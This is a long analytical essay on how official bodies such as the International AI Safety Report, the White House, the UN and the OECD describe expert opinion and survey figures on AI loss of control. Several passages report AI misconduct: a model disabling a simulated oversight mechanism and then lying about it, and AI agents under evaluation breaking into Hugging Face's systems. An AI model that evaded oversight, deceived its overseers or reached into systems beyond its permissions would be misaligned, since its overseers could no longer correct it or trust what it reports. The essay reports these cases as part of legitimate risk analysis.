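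The full reports mention disagreement in the running text rather than in a separate section. The 2025 report says that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and undertakes to identify areas of consensus as well as areas where views differ. The report published a year later says only that contributors "differ on some points". Neither passage specifies the points or who holds which view. A separate section lets a named person object to a particular claim, but it makes everyone who stays silent look like a supporter of the rest. When disagreement is spread through the text, readers learn more about the arguments and less about who holds them.

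Outside specialists saw early versions of the 2026 report. The panel, the senior advisers, civil society groups and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then commented on a consolidated draft, and the writers incorporated feedback "where appropriate". A phrase such as "some experts" probably gets through this kind of review more easily than a percentage, because nobody can call it wrong. This is an inference from the review process, not a reason the writers give.

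Bengio also started to issue shorter Key Updates between the full reports. In *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update*, Bengio (2025) explained in October that the field moves too quickly for a yearly publication. He said the update covers new capabilities and what they mean for several risks, including the oversight of AI systems. His foreword does not mention any change in what researchers believe.

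### The wording in 2025 and 2026

The two full reports describe the same two disagreements, about loss of control and about the pace of progress, in noticeably different terms.

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Views on the likelihood of loss of control | Three: implausible; likely; of modest likelihood but severe enough to warrant attention | Two: implausible; likely enough to merit attention because of the potential severity |
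| Period | "the next several years" | None |
| Where these views appear | Executive summary and section 2.2.3 | Section 2.2.2 only |
| Evidence that experts hold them | No references at the sentence on the three views | Two references for the disagreement, six for the view that extinction is plausible, four for the opposite view |
| Pace of future progress | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid | From a plateau to dramatic acceleration, in four scenarios for 2030 |
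| Evidence on the pace | Trends in computing power, data and algorithms; opposing arguments from experts | The same kinds of trends and arguments, plus the scenarios and some expert forecasts |

The 2025 International AI Safety Report distinguished experts who thought loss of control likely from those who saw a modest chance of something very severe. The 2026 wording puts both into one group. This group can include a researcher who gives loss of control an 80% chance and one who gives it 3%, since even a 3% chance of catastrophe may well merit attention. The new wording therefore omits that some experts consider loss of control likely. This matters to policymakers because a government would reorganise itself to deal with an 80% risk, rather than only insure against it as it would a 3% risk.

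Bengio and colleagues do not explain the change. Nothing in the text suggests that the experts who thought loss of control likely had changed their minds, and the AI Impacts surveys of 2023 and 2024 show, if anything, slightly more concern. The 2026 report may have dropped the distinction because nobody had defined the boundary between "modest" and "likely". The subject also became narrower. In 2025 the section introduced both "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, and "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they no longer oversee them. The 2026 section covers only active scenarios that are particularly severe, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Fewer experts would call this narrower event likely, which may explain part of the difference.

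The time limit also matters. Someone who expects humanity to lose control of AI around 2060 could have called it implausible "within the next several years" in 2025 but would belong in the other camp in 2026. The difference between the two editions therefore doesn't show that opinion has changed, because they describe answers to different questions.

The paragraph on loss of control in the 2026 executive summary does not mention disagreement about its likelihood. Bengio and colleagues state that current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas, and that models have become better at telling tests from real use. Someone who reads only the summary will not learn that some experts dismiss the risk or that others take extinction seriously. The 2025 summary included the views of both those who doubted that loss of control would occur and those who thought it likely.

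On present-day systems, the wording changed in the opposite direction. The 2025 report describes a "broad consensus" that current AI could not cause loss of control. The 2026 report states this without attributing it to experts, and adds that models already show early signs of the relevant capabilities. This change seems reasonable, since laboratories can test what a model can do today, and a count of expert opinions adds little to the test results.

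### How the likelihood depends on the pace

The International AI Safety Report connects the two verbal summaries by making the likelihood of loss of control depend partly on the speed of progress. The 2025 edition says that AI is unlikely to gain capabilities sufficient for loss of control within several years unless progress is extremely rapid, in which case nobody can rule it out.

Let R stand for extremely rapid progress and C for AI gaining those capabilities in the next several years. The writers' reasoning then has this form:

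P(C) = P(C | R) × P(R) + P(C | not R) × P(not R)

The first term is the chance of extremely rapid progress multiplied by the chance that the capabilities arrive in that case, and the second does the same for slower progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the capabilities have a 50% chance of arriving under extremely rapid progress and a 2% chance otherwise. The total is then about 4% if extremely rapid progress has a 5% probability, and about 21% if it has a 40% probability. The chance of active loss of control would be lower in both cases, because AI systems would also have to use the capabilities against their overseers.

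The answer therefore depends heavily on P(R), and the 2025 International AI Safety Report gives no value for it. The report describes all three speeds as compatible with expert opinion and the available evidence. Readers can't tell from this whether extremely rapid progress is unlikely or about as likely as the other two, and they may assume that the three speeds are equally probable because they are listed side by side, although nobody has claimed this.

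The 2026 report has a more detailed description of the possible futures. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) developed four scenarios for 2030, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce with a historical comparison for each:

- Progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960. AI can quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but remains unreliable and needs a lot of human support.
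- Progress slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did after the 1960s. AI becomes a useful assistant that can run errands online but cannot learn new skills robustly.
- Progress continues, as it did for computer chips under Moore's law. AI completes many professional tasks that might take a person a month, with people setting the direction.
- Progress accelerates, as DNA sequencing did from 2000 to 2020. AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, though it still mostly lags behind them in physical tasks.

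The first scenario widens the range, since even the slowest of the three speeds in 2025 was an advance. The scenarios are also much easier to check than "rapid", because in 2030 people will be able to say roughly which of them happened. The report doesn't indicate how probable each scenario is. It calls all four plausible and says there is "little expert consensus" on which trajectory is most likely.

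Survey forecasts could have provided a rough probability for the last scenario. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast was a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so the figure for 2030 lies between the two. The survey's definition covers every task, including physical ones, so it is more demanding than the OECD's scenario. Respondents as a group would presumably have given that scenario more than a 10% chance, which is too high to call remote.

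### Where the writers print figures for expert opinion

The following table lists the main statements about what researchers or forecasters expect in the report's sections on future capabilities and loss of control, with any figures and qualifications the report gives for them.

| Edition and section | Claim | Figure | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, 1.3 | Progress has often surpassed experts' expectations | None for the expectations | Benchmark scores may not reflect real-world performance |
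| 2025, 1.3 | Experts disagree on whether scaling and refining current methods can produce broadly human-level AI | None | Arguments for both sides |
| 2025, 2.2.3 | Some researchers expect highly capable AI sooner than people used to | None | None |
| 2026, 1.3 | AI will improve at a difficult mathematics test | 50% chance of 55% accuracy by 2027 and 75% by 2030 | The skills may not carry over to other fields |
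| 2026, 1.3 | Self-driving vehicles will still have limited deployment in 2030 | None | Reasons such as regulation and infrastructure |
| 2026, 1.3 | AI will use a substantial share of US electricity by the end of 2030 | 7.4% | "Median scenario" |
| 2026, 1.3 | AI progress may speed up about threefold | Medians of 20% and 8% from two groups | "Pilot study" |

The third row is the closest that Bengio and the other writers come to the subject of the AI Impacts surveys in their discussion of loss of control. They say concern has grown partly because some researchers now expect highly capable AI earlier than before. The sentence has three references but no date or share of researchers, so readers learn the direction of the change but not its size. The writers could have shown the size by citing the thirteen-year shift in the AI Impacts arrival date, which was public well before that edition's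 evidence cut-off of 5 December 2024.

The writers' rules for sources would have allowed them to cite the surveys of AI researchers. Bengio and the other writers listed signs of a high-quality source, including a clear description of methods, an open discussion of limitations and influence in the scientific community. They did not require peer review. They also included survey results on other subjects, such as a survey of over 65,000 software developers in section 1.2, in which 63% of the professionals said they used AI tools at work, up from 44% a year earlier.

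Some statements about experts have neither a figure nor a reference. In the introduction to the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues write that "most experts" expect AI to continue to improve. "Most" is a claim about numbers that the reader has to take on trust, although few people would dispute it.

### What the forecasts of 2026 add

In his foreword to the 2026 report, Bengio wrote that it included "more specific scenarios and forecasts" to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. These drew on new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research organisation that collects predictions from experts and from people with a record of accurate forecasting.

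The pilot study in the last row of the table is the best example of what a number can add. Bengio and colleagues first write that experts disagree about whether AI could dramatically accelerate AI research, which could mean that one camp puts the probability at 1% and another at 99%. They then report two groups' estimates of the probability that, within the next few years, two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with a strong forecasting record. The typical member of either group therefore thought such an acceleration less likely than not. The medians differ by a factor of two and a half, which is a real disagreement but a much smaller one than readers might imagine from the word "disagree".

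The study also reports that "forecasters' estimates" rise to 18% if AI systems come to outperform human researchers on projects that take a month. These are presumably the superforecasters' estimates, since 18% would be a fall for the other group. A policymaker can learn from this which development would change the forecasters' minds, and so what to watch for, but could not learn it from a phrase like "some experts".

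The International AI Safety Report does not give the number of people who answered in the pilot study or how much answers varied within each group. It cites the same FRI work three times in the section, twice with numbers and once, on self-driving vehicles, without. It also leaves unclear which problems the mathematics forecast covers. The forecast concerns FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to challenge AI. The report applies the forecast to "undergraduate-level" problems, but its technical supplement describes three tiers, of which the easiest is at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the next needs graduate-level knowledge and the hardest is research.

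Errors are easier to find in numbers than in phrases such as "computing power will grow substantially". In the opening box of section 1.3, Bengio and colleagues write that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. A few pages later, they extend the current trend of fivefold growth a year and arrive at roughly 3,000-fold. The first figure corresponds to three years of growth (5 × 5 × 5 = 125) and the second to five.

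None of the forecasts in this section concerns human-level AI or an extinction-level outcome. The closest is the question about a threefold acceleration, because the International AI Safety Report says automated AI research could hasten loss of control. But the report's section on loss of control does not include the 20% and 8% figures, and describes likelihood only in words.

### The case for words

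The best reason for describing expert opinion in words is the state of the evidence. The International AI Safety Report says that research on general-purpose AI is in "a time of scientific discovery" and often "not yet settled science", so the report often does not offer confident views. It adds that current methods of managing AI risk do not provide the quantitative risk estimates available in other safety-critical fields. An AI researcher who answers "5%" on a questionnaire has nothing comparable to the component tests and operating records that an engineer uses to calculate the chance of a reactor failure, although the two numbers look alike in print.

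Expert expectations have also been a poor guide to progress. The 2025 International AI Safety Report notes that AI has often done better on widely used benchmarks than experts expected. On one mathematics test, scores rose from about 5% to almost 95% in three years. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, after the report had been written, its chair, Bengio, added a note that the model had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that "many experts, including myself" had until recently thought out of reach. His own mistake gave him reason to be cautious about other experts' forecasts. In all these examples, however, AI progressed faster than experts expected. This suggests that experts may predict capabilities too late, which is a reason to publish their forecast dates with a warning rather than leave them out.

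Describing the disagreement in words also leaves room to explain its causes. The International AI Safety Report traces it to three questions: whether AI systems will be able to undermine human control, whether they will tend to do so, and whether people will deploy them in settings that give them the opportunity. It then reviews the evidence on each.

On capabilities, the International AI Safety Report describes a laboratory test in which a model told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. It also notes that agents at the time still lost track of long tasks, and that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to obtain cloud computing. On tendencies, it describes an AI agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went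 to the old location, having learned a different goal from the one they intended. On deployment, the report considers how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do.

A single probability hides all this. Imagine two researchers who estimate the three factors as follows (the numbers are invented, and each factor assumes the ones before it):

| | Capabilities | Tendency | Opportunity | Product |
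|---|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 90% | 10% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Second researcher | 10% | 90% | 50% | 4.5% |

A survey would record 4.5% for both. Yet if they learned for certain that AI systems would gain the necessary capabilities, the first would raise the estimate only to 5% and the second to 45%. They also disagree about what research would help, since the first thinks AI systems will probably be well behaved and the second thinks they will probably be weak. Policymakers who know these reasons can follow the evidence on each factor, which they could not do with the number alone. This is a good argument for giving the reasons, and the 2026 section is much more informative than the corresponding passages of the UK papers. But a report can give both the reasons and the number, as the passage on accelerating research does.

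The reports' purpose also allows a practical defence like DSIT's, that a call to prepare does not need an exact probability. Both full reports say that managing a potential loss of control could require substantial preparation in advance, and that its likelihood, nature and timing are "unusually ambiguous". They recommend no policies. The 2026 report adds that including a risk in the chapter does not imply that it is likely or severe. But how much a government should spend on preparation depends on the probability.

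The available surveys also fit the section on loss of control less well than they first appear to, although the writers do not raise this objection. The AI Impacts question concerns extinction or disempowerment resulting from loss of control, whereas the reports concern loss of control itself, which can vary in severity. Respondents who answer consistently must rate loss of control as at least as likely as loss of control with that outcome, so the survey's median of 10% gives a lower limit for their median estimate of loss of control, but no upper limit. The question also had no deadline, while the 2025 writers were concerned with the next several years. A respondent could answer 10% while placing nearly all of the danger after 2040. An accurate citation would have needed a sentence or two on these differences.

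That would add little to a report of this length, and Bengio and colleagues list the lack of "uncertainty estimation" about future capabilities and tendencies as a key gap in the evidence on loss of control. A survey of researchers cannot close that gap, because it measures only beliefs about the risk. It can show how widely those beliefs vary and how many researchers would count as thinking loss of control likely, a group that Bengio and colleagues dropped from their description between 2025 and 2026.

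## Other official reports: printing survey figures or asking experts directly

Bengio's teams described expert opinion on human-level AI in words, though they could have printed survey figures. Among other public bodies, the White House printed results from an outside survey in 2016, and the OECD and the UN wrote their own questions and sent them to experts in 2023 and 2024. GO-Science also informally consulted more than fifty people for Annex A but did not publish a tally.

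### The figures in the White House report of 2016

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) set out the US government's view of AI near the end of the Obama administration. The Council coordinates science policy across the executive branch. A subcommittee of its officials wrote the report after five public workshops and a public request for information that drew 161 responses.

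In a passage on how to monitor progress, the officials summarised Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey. They wrote that 80% of respondents believed human-level general AI would eventually arrive, and that half thought it at least 50% likely by 2040. Most respondents also expected it to surpass human intelligence at some point. The officials presented the 2040 figure as a median probability, not a prediction.

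The National Science and Technology Council called these predictions "highly uncertain" and gave reasons in a footnote. A review of fifty years of technology forecasts had found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip. Another review covered 95 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, most of which put general AI within the next twenty years, regardless of when they were made. These reasons are more informative than DSIT's remark that the surveys "have been critiqued". The Council described the survey as one of AI researchers, although the questionnaire went to four different groups of experts. It also gave no sample size, response rate or fieldwork dates.

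Müller and Bostrom also asked how human-level AI would affect humanity in the long run. Their respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three, but the officials left this out of their summary. DSIT and GO-Science also left out such estimates when they cited other surveys seven years later, so the omission is not unique to the UK papers.

### A survey at odds with the official view

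In the cover letter, the president's science adviser and the US chief technology officer wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed broad human intelligence in the next 20 years, that is, by 2036. This is hard to reconcile with the survey. If a respondent's estimate rose in a straight line from zero in 2016 to 50% in 2040, it would reach about 42% by 2036. To agree with the letter, the median respondent would have to place nearly all of the 50% between 2036 and 2040.

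The National Science and Technology Council relied instead on what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. The footnote to that sentence gives a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries in the future. Since 2030 was only fourteen years away, some experts evidently disagreed. The officials may have had good reasons to discount the survey, given what they knew about long-range forecasts, but they didn't say they were discounting it, and readers can see the disagreement only because the footnote includes the range.

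Some responses to the public request for information made similar claims about what most experts think. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, reprinted a selection of the responses in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Stephen Smith, responding for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wrote that "most AI researchers are skeptical" about superintelligent AI as Bostrom had described it in a recent book. Sven Koenig, responding for a similar professional body, wrote that most experts considered superintelligence decades away and possibly unattainable.

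Neither of the passages that MIRI reprinted includes a count. Officers of a professional society probably know their field well, but they also have an interest in how the public sees it, and both complained of exaggerated fears. Smith's claim may be compatible with the survey, because a researcher can expect machines to surpass people eventually and still doubt Bostrom's account of how it would happen. But an official who read only one of the two sources would have got a different impression depending on which it was, since the submissions described most researchers as sceptical and the survey found that most expected superhuman AI.

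In a third submission, Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, argued that without "any quantifiable risk", officials should avoid alarming language about AI. A survey of beliefs doesn't quantify the risk in the way he probably meant, but it does provide numbers to discuss, and the officials cited a paper that contained such numbers.

### Why the figures did not affect policy

The National Science and Technology Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears are justified, so its reasoning does not depend on when such AI will arrive. It recommended dealing with the security, privacy and safety risks of existing systems and investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

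DSIT made the same kind of argument in 2023 when it called for research "regardless of likelihood", but it used the argument to justify taking the risk seriously, while the American officials used it to give the risk a small place in policy. The argument depends on the claim that no other policy would become worthwhile at a higher probability, and neither office tested that claim against a range of probabilities.

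The claim is also more plausible if human-level AI is far away. If it were five years away and the fears were justified, a government would presumably want more than ordinary privacy rules and a research budget. This may be why the officials dismissed the figures as a guide to current policy but still wanted more of them. They called surveys of expert judgment useful, particularly if repeated often enough to show changes, and also suggested forecasting tournaments, in which participants have money at stake.

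But their formal recommendation on monitoring does not mention surveys. In it, they tell the subcommittee to watch for milestones, report regularly to senior officials, and update the list of milestones as "the consensus of experts changes over time". Researchers at the workshops had suggested milestones such as a robot that does routine housework as well as a person, or a single method that replaces several specialised ones. Officials can observe milestones directly, but they would still need experts to decide which ones matter.

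Later surveys support the advice about repetition. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 50% date of 2040, and respondents to the first AI Impacts survey, a few years later, gave 2061. The two teams asked different people about differently defined events, so an official could not conclude from these dates that researchers had become far more cautious. Shifts within the AI Impacts series are much better evidence of a change in opinion, although the respondents also changed from round to round.

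The White House report is also some evidence against the fear that a printed percentage will dominate a document. The officials printed the figure, explained why they distrusted it and reached a conclusion that gave it little weight. But this is only one example, and a forecast date of 2040 is much less likely to make headlines than a chance of extinction.

### The UN's poll of 348 experts

The UN Secretary-General formed the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 to recommend how the world should govern AI. For the body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the Secretary-General's technology office ran a poll of experts, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, from 13 to 25 May 2024. The poll received answers from 348 people from 68 countries.

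The technology office chose invitees from its own contacts and those of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, including people who had attended the Body's expert discussions. It kept inviting others while the poll was open, particularly from regions with little voice in debates about AI, and partly on the recommendation of people who had already replied. The annex on the poll doesn't give the number of people invited, so readers cannot calculate a response rate. For a second poll, held in August 2024 on the benefits of AI, the Body reported more than 1,000 invitations and 121 respondents, a response rate of at most 12%.

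Respondents rated their concern that harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" in the next 18 months, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). They gave one overall rating and one for each of 14 kinds of harm. For the overall rating, 71% chose 4 or 5. The table shows eight of the 14 kinds of harm. Its last two columns compare average ratings from the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia, with those from everywhere else.

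| Harm | Concerned or very concerned | Average, Western group | Average, other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Use in armed conflict by states | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from control over AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and others | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Discrimination | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 |
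| Harms to labour, such as unemployment | 52% | 3.36 | 3.54 |
| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of human control | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

The Advisory Body states the first five percentages in its text. The last three are sums of shares that it charts separately. Two of the cross-references give the wrong letter, and the one for discrimination leads to intellectual property, so the descriptions of the harms are more reliable for matching the text to the chart.

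Loss of control came second to last, but the question covered only 18 months, so the poll doesn't show that experts around the world consider it a minor risk. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe from loss of control at 10%, spread evenly over the next fifty years. Only 0.3% falls within the first 18 months, and even less if she expects the danger to grow with the technology. She could honestly answer "not concerned" and still belong to the half of AI Impacts respondents who gave at least 10% in 2023. The poll's list of harms also did not include extinction.

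A rating of concern also combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. One person may rate his concern about disinformation at 5 because he is certain it will get worse, and another may give loss of control the same high rating because even a 1% chance seems intolerable. Such ratings are adequate for finding out what worries people, but nobody can convert them into probabilities or check them against later events.

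Respondents from outside the Western group were more concerned about loss of control than those within it, by about a third of a point on the five-point scale, one of the largest regional gaps in the poll. This counts against the idea that mainly people in rich Western countries worry about this risk. A survey that recruits through machine-learning conferences could in principle make the same comparison, but its sample depends on where published authors live, whereas the UN office could seek out respondents in Africa and Latin America.

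Only 127 of the 348 respondents said they had technical expertise in training or developing AI, whereas everyone AI Impacts meant to invite had published at a technical venue. This expertise made little difference to the overall ratings, which averaged 3.95 among people who had it and 4.00 among the others. Gender mattered more, with women averaging 4.17 and men 3.82 among those without the expertise. A sample with a different balance of men and women would therefore have produced a different overall result.

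The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI described the poll as a snapshot of perceptions and advised caution with one regional chart because its sample was small, but considered the 348 respondents "a strong, balanced global sample". The office had deliberately balanced the sample between the Western group (175 people) and everyone else (173), and between men and women, but it was not a random sample of any population of experts. The UN's library entry for the report, under the body's name, calls the poll "the most comprehensive global horizon scanning exercise on AI risks to date". That may be true of the range of countries and harms it covered, but the 2023 AI Impacts survey had eight times as many respondents.

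Some verbal summaries of the poll are based on very few people. The Advisory Body wrote that one in six of those who were very concerned about unintended harms expected AI agents to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025. About 16% of respondents were very concerned about unintended autonomous actions and 11% about unintended interactions. One in six of these respondents is between nine and sixteen people, depending on how many were very concerned about both.

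The Advisory Body used the results mainly to argue for wider representation. It reasoned that because concern varied by region and gender, a policy agenda written by a narrow group could miss what worries everyone else. The poll supports this reasonably well, because the argument depends only on a difference between groups, not on an accurate estimate for the whole field.

### The OECD's ten priority risks

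The OECD also asked experts directly but published a ranking. In March 2023, as part of a project on global existential risks, it held a closed session on emerging AI risks with a small group of specialists it had selected (OECD, 2023). It then set up an Expert Group on AI Futures. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) presented potential risks such as surveillance, job displacement and mass manipulation as ones that "experts raise".

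The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) says the group's task was to help policymakers act today, starting by taking stock of possible risks, benefits and policy approaches. On 18 and 20 September 2023, members discussed early results of an OECD survey on these subjects. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) records that they met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

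By the fifth meeting, the OECD (2024) had compiled 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options through research, discussion and a survey of the group's members. It then cut each list to ten and published the resulting report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, in November 2024. The ten priority risks include sophisticated cyberattacks, disinformation and harm to democracy, concentration of power, incidents in critical systems, and worse inequality and poverty.

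Several of these were also top concerns in the UN poll, whose top three included disinformation and unequal control over AI. The agreement is mildly reassuring because the two bodies used different methods, but both chose whom to ask and may have chosen similar people.

A list of the top ten risks helps governments decide what to work on first, and the OECD paired it with ten policy priorities, such as clearer liability rules and "red lines" for AI. The list shows less about what members believe than a survey would. A risk can be included because it is likely, because it would be severe or because governments could easily do something about it. The eleventh risk is left out even if members considered it almost as important as the tenth.

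The method also mixes survey answers with members' discussion of early results and findings that staff add from the literature, so a reader cannot tell how much of the final list comes from independent answers. Discussion can improve judgments by correcting misunderstandings and raising new arguments, but it can also make a group look more united than its members were at the start. AI Impacts avoids this problem by questioning people separately, though its respondents never hear each other's arguments.

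### The UN's scientific panel

The Advisory Body's first recommendation was an international scientific panel, and the UN General Assembly created one in August 2025. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and a fuller one is due in 2027, according to *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters story in The Standard.

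In a statement accompanying the preliminary report, Bengio said science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio's statement, like GO-Science's 2023 conclusion about existential risk, concerns what the evidence can rule out. It does not indicate how many experts expect such harm.

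In September 2026, the panel then published a brief on a security incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the press release announcing the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. These are close to the three factors in the International AI Safety Report, but the panel could now cite an event as well as laboratory tests.

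The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI distinguishes between what the incident showed and what more capable agents might do. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control from more capable agents, but it adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. That caveat is a useful precaution against the inference Hagemann made in 2016, that there was no reason for alarm because no risk had been measured. However, a government can't tell from it whether the panel's members consider severe loss of control remote or likely.

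The panel could find out by polling its own members. Forty people are too few to represent the field, but each could give a probability for the same clearly defined event, and the panel could publish all forty answers anonymously. Readers would know which group had answered, unlike with the UN's 2024 poll.

### What each practice can show

Readers can check a published survey independently of the official who cites it. Anyone who doubts the White House's summary can look up Müller and Bostrom's paper and find the one-in-three figure that the officials omitted. For the UN poll, readers have only what the Advisory Body published, but that is much more than most official bodies provide. The annex breaks the answers down by region, gender and technical expertise.

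Consultations that official bodies run themselves are harder to repeat. The UN office asked respondents whether their concern had changed in the past three months, and half said it had increased, while almost nobody said it had decreased. This is a weak substitute for a second poll, because people who are worried now may misremember how worried they were before. But a second poll would probably reach different people, because the invitations spread through personal recommendations.

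Officials can get results much sooner by running their own consultation. The Advisory Body published its results four months after the fieldwork, whereas AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its 2024 survey. AI changes so fast that officials who rely on outside surveys may have to cite opinions that respondents no longer hold. The Advisory Body could also ask about matters that AI Impacts' extinction questions do not cover, such as which groups of people AI might harm. Of the 188 people who gave a usable answer to that question, 46 named the global South and 43 named marginalised communities.

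That result also shows how much the answer can depend on who is invited. The office had sought respondents from outside the West, some of whom live in the countries they named. It was right to ask them, and a poll of conference authors would probably have missed much of what they said. But a different list of invitees would have given a different figure from 46 in 188.

Printing figures from a published survey is therefore the better practice for the probability of extinction or the date of human-level AI, because those answers are useful mainly as part of a series that outsiders can check. An official body usually has to ask experts itself about near-term harms and regional differences. It could also do both by adding one question from an AI Impacts survey, word for word, to its own poll. If the UN office had added such a question to its list of fourteen items, it could have learned whether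 a more international and less technical group gives the same answer as machine-learning researchers.

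## Whether the surveys are sound enough for official use

A survey figure improves an official report only if officials can trust the survey. Critics of the AI Impacts surveys say that too few of the invited researchers answered and that the questions encourage alarming answers. Others say that no respondent, however well chosen, can give a meaningful probability of human extinction.

### Melanie Mitchell's fact-check

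In Annex A, GO-Science cited a 2023 post by Melanie Mitchell that fact-checked a popular claim, based on the 2022 survey, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI killing everyone. Sundin recommended the post in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* and gave figures to support the same objection. AI Impacts had invited 4,271 researchers, of whom 738 (17%) replied and 162 (4%) answered the question behind the claim.

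The critics are right that the claim should refer to half of those who answered a particular question. In 2022, another 149 people received a more general version of that question, and their median answer was 5%. But the 4% figure makes the survey look worse than it was, because AI Impacts put the question to only a random subset of its respondents. With a random group of 162, an estimate of about half has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points. That imprecision matters much less than the possibility that the 83% who never replied think differently.

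Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face (and not the author of the fact-check), said in the 2024 Scientific American article that she had ignored her invitation to the survey because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that people with less e-mail and people keen to make their voices heard would be more likely to take part, which would favour junior researchers. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. An official who cites the survey as the view of "AI researchers" is therefore relying on AI Impacts' choice of conferences.

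AI Impacts replies that its 15% response rate in 2023 was normal or high for a survey of this kind. A 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but would have predicted about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. The University College London survey had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts recruited competently, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased.

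### People who started and dropped out

AI Impacts has a strong reply to the concern that people who quit the 2023 questionnaire partway skewed its results. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. To see how much the other 5% could matter, AI Impacts assumes the worst case, that they were the least concerned 5%.

Imagine 100 people who start the survey, ranked from least to most concerned. The true median lies between the 50th and the 51st. If the five least concerned leave, those two people become the 45th and 46th of the 95 who remain. The true median is then at about the 47th percentile of the recorded answers, slightly below the reported median. More generally, if a share f of the starters is missing and all of them belong at the bottom of the ranking, the true median is at this percentile of the recorded answers:

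p = (0.5 − f) / (1 − f)

If the least concerned 5% of participants dropped out before the end, the median for the whole group would fall at the 47.4th percentile of the recorded answers. AI Impacts then supposes that the least concerned 5% of those who reached the end also skipped the second extinction question. This raises the missing share to 9.75% and moves the median to the 44.6th percentile. AI Impacts gives the two results as the 47.5th and 45th percentiles. The recorded answer at both is still 5%, so dropout on this scale would not have changed the reported median.

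This reassurance is weaker for the 2022 survey, the one available to the UK government in October 2023. According to Grace and colleagues, 73% of respondents finished it, and 559 of the 738 answered the question about long-run impact. AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* also puts the share who reached that question at three quarters. With f at 24%, the true median could be as low as the 34th percentile of the recorded answers. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 0%. The worst-case median for 2022 is therefore above zero but could be well below 5%. That worst case is unlikely, since people abandon questionnaires for many reasons.

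Even the 2023 result could have been different if enough people were missing from the survey. On the impact question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If all the missing people would have answered below 5%, the median would still be 5% or more as long as they made up no more than about 13% of the total.

Another 492 people, 15% of the 3,270 who opened the 2023 survey, left without answering anything. If they and everyone who skipped the impact question had answered below 5%, only 48% of the 3,270 would have given 5% or more, and the median would have been just below 5%. That assumption is very pessimistic. AI Impacts points out that the 492 could see only the first three pages, and that extinction appears only on the third.

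### People who never opened the survey

About 15,200 of the 18,459 researchers with working addresses never opened the 2023 survey, and the calculation for dropouts is no use for estimating their views. If everyone who didn't answer the impact question would have given less than 5%, only 8% of all reachable researchers would give 5% or more. If they would all have given at least 5%, the share would be 94%. The true share could be anywhere between these figures, so the case for the survey depends on separate evidence about who didn't take part and why.

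The invitation did not mention risk, so researchers were unlikely to decline because of that subject, although the e-mails named the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, which may have hinted at it. In 2022, Katja Grace tried invitations with different combinations of logos, including that of the safety-focused Machine Intelligence Research Institute. All had response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, but a strong effect would probably have been visible.

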